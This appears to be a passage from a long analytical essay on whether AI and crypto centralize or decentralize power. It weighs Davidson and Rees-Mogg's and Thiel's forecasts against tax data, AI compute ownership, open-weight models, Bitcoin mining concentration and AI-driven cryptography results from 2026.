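These ratios show what governments collect, whereas the forecast was about what they *could* collect. The forecast could still be right if governments had plenty of unused capacity in 1997 and have been using it up, but Denmark makes that hard to believe. It collected 45.2% of GDP in 2024. If its capacity had halved since 1997, it could have collected at least 90% of GDP then. If its capacity had fallen by 70%, it could have collected over 150%.

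The average ratio of tax to GDP can hide a change in who pays. If the very rich move their money abroad and wage earners make up the difference, the ratio stays the same. It also leaves out borrowing and regulation. But on the OECD's figures, corporate taxes rose from 2.4% of GDP in 1990 to 3.8% in 2023, even though companies can move profits across borders more easily than most people can move abroad. Governments cut their headline rates from the mid-1980s, as one would expect if they were competing for business, but they often made up the revenue by closing exemptions.

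Ireland's ratio fell from 30.8% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2024. The OECD attributes the fall since 2010 largely to an exceptional jump in measured GDP in 2015, so the decline offers less support for the forecast than it appears to.

### Weyl's review and Thiel's defence

In *Sovereign Nonsense* (2022), the economist Glen Weyl checked many of the book's other predictions because he thought it had great influence among technologists and had received little scrutiny. He points out that the "digital gold" Davidson and Rees-Mogg described, encrypted claims on bars of metal, is quite different from bitcoin, which has no metal behind it, though admirers often credit the book with foreseeing bitcoin.

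This difference is worse for Davidson and Rees-Mogg's theory than Weyl suggests. Gold has to be stored in a vault, which police can enter. E-gold, the company whose fate Thiel described at COSM, was close to what they had predicted, and the authorities shut it down. Bitcoin has survived partly because it has no vault and no single operator to prosecute. Davidson and Rees-Mogg were right that people would want money outside government control, but governments could still use force against the kind they described.

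They also expected Canada, Belgium and Italy to break up, but all three are intact. Italy's Northern League, which they thought would lead the north out of the country, became a national party instead. Weyl adds that secession was more common in the decades before 1997 than after, the reverse of what they expected.

Some of their facts were already wrong when they wrote. They said that Peru had the world's fastest economic growth in 1994, but Weyl finds that it came ninth. He is less convincing on literacy. He says the official survey did not find, as they claimed, that as many as 90 million American adults lacked basic skills. But the US government's National Adult Literacy Survey, published in 1993, did place about 90 million adults in its two lowest levels, although many of them could read simple texts.

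Weyl's more important objection is that Davidson and Rees-Mogg treat the state as a seller of protection and ignore its other services. This may explain why taxes didn't fall. Across the OECD, social security contributions grew from 4.5% of GDP in 1965 to 8.8% in 2023. They largely fund benefits such as pensions and health care, and voters' demand for those has little to do with the cost of violence.

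Thiel answers the critics in advance in his 2020 preface to Davidson and Rees-Mogg's book. He concedes that they missed, "above all", the rise of China, and that China crushed Hong Kong, which they had considered a model for the future. But he thinks the trends they described are "still at work today": winner-take-all economics, competition between jurisdictions, the shift away from mass production and the "arguable obsolescence of interstate warfare". He considers China's rise less a refutation than "a dramatic raising of the stakes".

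Russia invaded Ukraine two years later, so the point about warfare is much less convincing now. Thiel's list also leaves out the collapse of taxation, which was their central forecast. China is a major omission because they argued that information technology would weaken large states, and the Chinese government has used it to strengthen one. That is strong evidence against the theory.

Thiel's claim that AI favours the state is his own addition. Weyl notes that Davidson and Rees-Mogg never considered that AI might centralize power. Gane and Burrows find that their book does discuss automated agents, but as cheap replacements for employees. They think the book matters more as a political programme than as a forecast, because rich readers can help to build the world it describes. That would explain the book's influence without supporting its theory of history.

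### Did centralization peak in 1950?

Davidson and Rees-Mogg gave one passage the heading "History in Reverse", and Srinivasan similarly argues in *The Network State* (2022) that centralization peaked around 1950 and has been declining since. At the peak, he says, the United States had one telephone company and three television networks, and the world had two superpowers.

Whether he is right depends on the measure. The United Nations had 60 members in 1950 and has 193 now, so more governments hold sovereignty. Anyone with a phone can publish to the world, which only a few broadcasters could do then. But the state's share of the economy has grown. France was the most heavily taxed OECD country in 1965, at 33.9% of GDP, and by 2024 the average OECD country taxed more than that. The date also reflects American history. In China, the Communist Party had only just taken power in 1950, and it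 spent the following decade bringing farms and factories under its control.

Since 1950, some kinds of control have become more dispersed and others more concentrated, so this history gives no reason to expect AI to follow a general trend towards decentralization.

### Did the government classify physics?

Andreessen met Biden administration officials in May 2024 and came away "very scared", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had objected that nobody can restrict mathematics. By his account, officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, that those areas had stopped advancing, and that it would do the same to the mathematics behind AI if necessary.

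Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputes Andreessen's description of the meetings, TechCrunch reported. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, called the account "True" in a post that MRC Free Speech America (2026), a partisan conservative site, reported. His support adds little evidence because he worked for the rival administration. Officials' public actions don't match the threat Andreessen described. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being and recommended monitoring them.

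The history is partly right. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. The government also kept research on fusion power secret until 1958. But most nuclear physics was still published openly, and government laboratories kept advancing the secret parts, developing a hydrogen bomb by 1952. Secrecy also didn't stop the Soviet Union from testing an atomic bomb in 1949.

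Cryptography is a closer precedent because it is mathematics. British government mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography, the family of methods behind bitcoin's signatures, in the early 1970s and kept it secret. American academics found it independently within a few years and published it. A physical bottleneck helped nuclear secrecy, since a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that few people can produce. Officials who wanted to restrict AI would similarly have a better chance of controlling chips than of controlling the mathematics.

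### Mountains and freedom

Buterin argues that easily defended places tend to be freer. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes his passage on Switzerland, his main example. He admires the country's "ease of voluntary trade and difficulty of involuntary invasion". He also cites the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the anthropologist James C. Scott described peoples who lived beyond the reach of the lowland kingdoms for centuries.

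Mountains did help the early Swiss, who beat Habsburg armies at Morgarten in 1315 and Sempach in 1386. But neighbouring Tyrol is just as mountainous, and the Habsburgs ruled it for more than five centuries. French troops overran Switzerland in 1798 and imposed a centralized republic. Terrain seems to have given the Swiss a chance to govern themselves, which they used unusually well. Afghanistan is also very hard to conquer, but it is not a liberal society.

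The highland peoples fit the claim about defence better than the claim about trade. Scott describes how they stayed free partly by moving often and growing root crops that tax collectors could not easily find or carry away, which made it hard to build wealth. Nielsen wonders how defence trades off against innovation, and the highland peoples seem to have given up a lot for their defence. Scott also thought this way of life had largely ended by the middle of the twentieth century, as roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills. This means a natural defence lasts only until someone invents a way around it. Buterin would probably accept Scott's account, since he blames modern transport for helping the totalitarian empires of the 1940s.

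### From mainframes to personal computers, and back

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, draws on the history of the personal computer in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory. In the 1960s computers were huge, expensive machines from companies such as IBM, and much of the left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian hobbyists thought small, cheap computers could free people instead, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. AI, by contrast, has moved into ever larger data centres, because developers make it more capable by adding computing power, data and electricity.

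Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected the microprocessor to favour small groups. Chips did become cheap enough for everyone to own one, but that also allowed a few companies to buy hundreds of thousands of them and wire them together. One such case is enough to refute the idea that cheaper computing always spreads power, but not to show that AI must concentrate it.

Only a handful of past technologies are on this scale, and a writer who already knows how each one turned out can usually find a feature that explains them all. Suppose two of four past technologies centralized power and two spread it, and a theorist considers five features that each technology either has or lacks. Even if coin tosses decided which technologies had each feature, the chance that at least one feature matched all four outcomes would be about 28%, or 1 − (15/16)⁵. Davidson and Rees-Mogg list five such features for technology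 alone, besides topography, climate and microbes. Each case also has several causes, so it is hard to know how much the technology contributed.

Old cases are more useful for suggesting mechanisms to look for in AI. Davidson and Rees-Mogg give a good example, the machine gun. In the late nineteenth century, European armies had a near monopoly on it and used it to expand their empires. After the Second World War, when it had become widely available, it helped to destroy those empires. The weapon's effect depended on who could get one, and open-weight models raise the same question of access about AI.

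Personal computers gave their owners independence because they were good enough for letters and accounts, even though large organisations still had far bigger machines. A small AI model on a laptop can give its owner similar independence for translating a document or writing a simple program, but not for trading or cyber-attacks, where the side with the better model can win.

Barak thinks concentration may be the "default path" but is not inevitable, because legislators and institutions can still decide how much efficiency to give up for individual autonomy. He also doubts that a few powerful organisations could build AI first and spread control of it afterwards, and compares the idea to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian regimes.

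## AI and crypto in use in 2025 and 2026

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures computing power by the chips' peak speed. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

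Few others can afford to catch up. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Even these companies are near the limit of what their income can cover. A June 2026 projection in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the five largest firms' capital spending exceeding their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

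The companies that train the best models often rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few and use those of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind's at 1.6 million, Anthropic's at 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab's at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI's at 0.6 million. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the rest of the business.

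The five leading labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran systems such as advertising, smaller companies' models and image generators. This may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) works through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. In that case, their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

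China is far behind in compute. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that the power and number of the chips inside. They put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

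### Training over the internet

One company can control AI chips spread across many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own distant sites from volunteers who train a model together over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a single training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, which would ease the strain on local power supplies but still leave one company to decide what to train and who could use it.

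Volunteer training would let more people take part in that decision, but home internet connections are slow. In ordinary training, each group of machines works through a batch of examples, calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, and exchanges the results with the others before the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, a single exchange over a typical home connection would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

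A method called DiLoCo lets each participant train on as many as 500 batches before exchanging anything, which cuts traffic 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. However, training becomes less efficient as more participants join. Eight participants need about 1.5 times the compute that one would need for the same result, and Epoch roughly extrapolates that 10,000 would need six times the compute of one.

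By December 2025, the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth as much compute as a frontier model. The compute used in volunteer training was growing about 20-fold a year, and that used in frontier training about fivefold. If both trends held, volunteer training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips to sustain that growth, and doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

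Bitcoin gives some reason for optimism about decentralized AI training, because it has attracted so much equipment by paying strangers for their computing. Epoch values Bitcoin's mining equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, roughly the price of an AI site large enough for a frontier training run. Mining chips can't train AI, but AI training networks can also pay contributors in cryptocurrency. Templar, the largest active network that Epoch found, has done this, though its computing speed was only about 1/300 that of a frontier data centre. Such networks use crypto to decentralize AI, although Thiel treated the two as opposites.

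### Who can run a good model

People who can't train a model can still download an open-weight one. These models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, on Epoch AI's index combining many tests. The lag varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber-attack and defence, in a summary dated October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

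The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public and by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Even with this lag, open models are capable enough to be used for harm. Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the update.

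It is also an overstatement to say that anyone can run the largest open models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so it takes 18 of them just to hold the model. A medium-sized company can rent that many, but a household can't buy them. People at home have to use smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models from a year earlier or less.

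American companies use Chinese open models heavily. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their report is good evidence for Andreessen's claim that customers will go elsewhere if they can, although in this case they are turning to models from China, the rival he most wants America to beat.

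All these comparisons use models that the public can try. The leading labs also have stronger, unreleased models, such as the internal Claude model that produced the cryptography results Anthropic published in November 2026. The true gap between the labs and everyone else is therefore larger than the published figures, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

### Who can cut others off

An AI lab can close a customer's account, and a cloud company can stop renting chips to a lab. Some labs rent from their competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 site. A lab in this position depends on a competitor, though a long contract and a large rent give the competitor good reason to keep the chips running.

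Governments can cut off far more people at once. In *AI*, a commentary that draws on press reports, Parekh (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil to have an American licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users. Moonshot, which had relied on foreign data centres to train Kimi K3, dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China.

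Anthropic and OpenAI have also made it harder for Chinese developers to train on the output of their models, a practice called distillation. According to reporting that Parekh relays, researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek estimated in October that the American lead could grow from 3–6 months to about 9 months if distillation were blocked completely.

People who have downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it. But an American start-up that counts on the next version depends on a Chinese company, which depends on chips that the US government can withhold.

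### Who controls crypto

Control is also concentrated in crypto, though how much varies widely between coins. Most Bitcoin miners join pools, because a small miner working alone might wait years to win a block. Pools share out the rewards and usually choose which payments go into a block. In 2025 the pool Foundry USA found roughly 30% of all blocks, AntPool 18% and ViaBTC 13%. The pseudonymous developer 0xB10C found that several smaller pools appeared to mine blocks assembled by AntPool, so AntPool's real share was probably higher.

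Stablecoins are much more centralized. These are tokens that a company issues on a blockchain and promises to redeem, usually for one dollar each. Tether had issued about 60% of them by value at the end of 2025, and Circle about a quarter. Both companies keep a list of blocked addresses in the program that runs the token, and coins at a listed address can't move. In August 2022, after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, Circle froze the coins at the sanctioned addresses. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order.

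A stablecoin therefore works much like the bank account that Bitcoin was meant to replace. It can reach people whose local banks are unreliable, but one company can freeze the money, and that company answers to a government.

Large institutions also own bitcoin itself. At the end of 2025, BlackRock's bitcoin fund held about 770,000 coins, the company Strategy about 670,000 and the US government about 325,000, together just under a tenth of all bitcoins. Owning coins doesn't give anyone a say in which payments the network accepts, so these holdings concentrate wealth more than control. But investors in a fund don't hold the keys to the coins, and most of the American funds store their coins with one company, Coinbase. A court could freeze those coins with an order to Coinbase as easily as it could freeze a bank account.

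Governments can seize coins from private holders too, because whoever has the key controls the coins, and police can sometimes get the key. In October 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken about 127,000 bitcoins, then worth some $15 billion, in a case against the head of an alleged fraud network in Cambodia.

### One measure for both

In 2017, Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed a way to compare such concentrations. Their Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, is the smallest number of parties that together control more than half of a system. Adding the parties' shares from the largest down until the total passes one half gives this number, which is the count of shares added. A low coefficient means concentrated control.

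In 2025, the two mining pools Foundry and AntPool together accounted for 48% of Bitcoin mining, and ViaBTC brought the total to 61%. The coefficient is 3 because it takes three pools to pass half. It is nearly 2, and by some counts Foundry and AntPool alone passed half in August 2025.

At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, and Google owned 5 million of them, or 25%. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's estimates for Microsoft, just under 3.5 million, and Amazon, roughly 2.5 million. Google and Microsoft together had about 42%, and Amazon brings this to 55%, so the coefficient is again 3. If the estimates for all three companies were a tenth too high, the coefficient would be 4.

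| What is counted | Largest shares | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin blocks, by pool (2025) | Foundry 30%, AntPool 18%, ViaBTC 13% | 3, at times 2 |
| Stablecoins, by issuer (end of 2025) | Tether 60% | 1 |
| AI chips, by owner (end of 2025) | Google 25%, Microsoft 17%, Amazon 13% | 3 |
| AI chips, by owner's home country (end of 2025) | United States, at least 71% | 1 |

On this measure, Bitcoin, the ledger that Thiel's side of the argument most admires, is as concentrated as the AI industry. But the measure leaves out how easily people can leave, which differs between the two. Bitcoin miners own their machines and can switch them to another pool within minutes. In June 2014 the pool GHash.IO briefly held more than half of Bitcoin's computing power, but its share fell quickly after alarmed miners left. Google's customers can also leave, but they take no computing power with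 them because Google owns the chips.

Bitcoin pools with a majority of the mining power could block other people's payments or reverse their own recent ones. Ownership of AI chips has no equivalent threshold at one half. Anthropic was using only about 7% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, and it trained some of the best models in the world.

Counting the labs that use the chips gives a higher coefficient than counting owners. The five leading labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That was 38% of the roughly 16 million running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or just over half of the 12 million running if they take six. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists other gaps in the ownership figures, including smuggled chips and data centres with several owners.

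Srinivasan and Lee proposed applying the measure to every essential part of a system and taking the lowest result. Both technologies score poorly. A 2025 survey of miners by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that one Chinese company, Bitmain, had made about 82% of their machines. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. Bitcoin is less dependent on new hardware, because the machines already installed would keep the ledger going if Bitmain closed, while AI companies constantly need new chips to stay competitive.

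### China's record on AI and crypto

Thiel supported his line by saying that the Chinese Communist Party loves AI and hates crypto. The party's record on crypto fits that claim well. China shut down Bitcoin mining in the spring of 2021 and declared all crypto transactions illegal that September. Cambridge researchers estimated that China did about three quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2019. By their estimate, its share fell to almost nothing after the shutdown, then recovered to about a fifth by early 2022 as miners carried on in secret.

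Bitcoin survived the ban, which was a severe test. Around half of the network's computing power disappeared within weeks, but payments continued, and the lost power was back by the end of the year, much of it in the United States. A hostile state with most of the machines on its territory could push them abroad but could not stop the ledger. The party's hostility to crypto also has limits. Hong Kong began licensing stablecoin issuers in August 2025.

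China's use of AI for policing also supports Thiel's claim. In the 2023 paper "AI-tocracy", the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found that local police bought more face-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases then reduced unrest. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more new software, including for private customers. This is better evidence than the party's enthusiasm for AI, because it shows the technology helping the state keep control.

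But Chinese companies also lead the world in open-weight models, which give control over a capable AI to anyone with enough chips. Developers must train these models to follow the party's censorship rules, but people abroad can remove the censorship, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 model in February 2025. Few companies in China have the compute to serve users worldwide from their own data centres, so giving models away is a sensible way to win users. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of chips may therefore explain the openness better than any change in attitude towards control.

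On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. If the draft becomes final, officials could still delay or refuse a future release, which would be more direct central control than Thiel's remark that the Chinese Communist Party loves AI suggests.

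### Whether cryptography stays beyond AI

Thiel described strong cryptography as the opposite of AI, and Srinivasan says it is one of the problems AI can't solve. In the autumn of 2026, AI weakened some strong cryptography, though much less than the headlines suggested.

The first results concerned RSA, an older system whose public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages or forge the signatures. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reported that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent on 3 September 2026, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude on 19 September. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines.

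This was excellent engineering with a method that mathematicians already knew. The work the method needs for a number *N* grows roughly as exp(1.92 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)). By this formula, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys, which puts old equipment that still uses them at risk. Bitcoin doesn't use RSA, and most websites that do have 2048-bit keys, which would take tens of billions of times as much work to break as the new record.

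Anthropic's results of 30 November were new mathematics about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers have used lattices to build systems meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model produced four papers, and a computer checked their proofs in the Lean language. Three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time.

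Quasi-polynomial time grows much more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size *n* = 1024, an exponential method might take 2ⁿ = 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, while a quasi-polynomial method that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps would take 1024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰. That is still far too many to carry out, but later work often improves on a first attack.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, says the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the lattice systems that the United States has adopted as standards. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. The panel expects the attack to improve and still advises organisations to move to the new standards. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

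A third set of findings is unpublished. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and officials urged a faster switch to newer systems, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these findings are separate from the lattice papers. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause this research. In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

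Outsiders can't tell from this which systems are weak or how badly, but they do know that two AI companies and a few government agencies have information about the security of everyone's systems that the owners don't have. Keeping it secret for a while is reasonable, since publishing it would help attackers before anyone could fix the weaknesses. But secrecy also gives those few organisations an advantage over everyone else, which is the kind of centralization that strong cryptography was supposed to prevent.

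None of the published results lets anyone steal bitcoins. If Bitcoin's signatures did become unsafe, they would be harder to replace than a bank's. A bank can order its staff to install new software, but thousands of independent Bitcoin users would have to agree on a new system and move their own coins to it. People who have lost their keys couldn't move theirs. The other users would have to either freeze those coins or leave them for the first thief who could forge a signature, and many people bought bitcoin because nobody was supposed to be able to freeze it.
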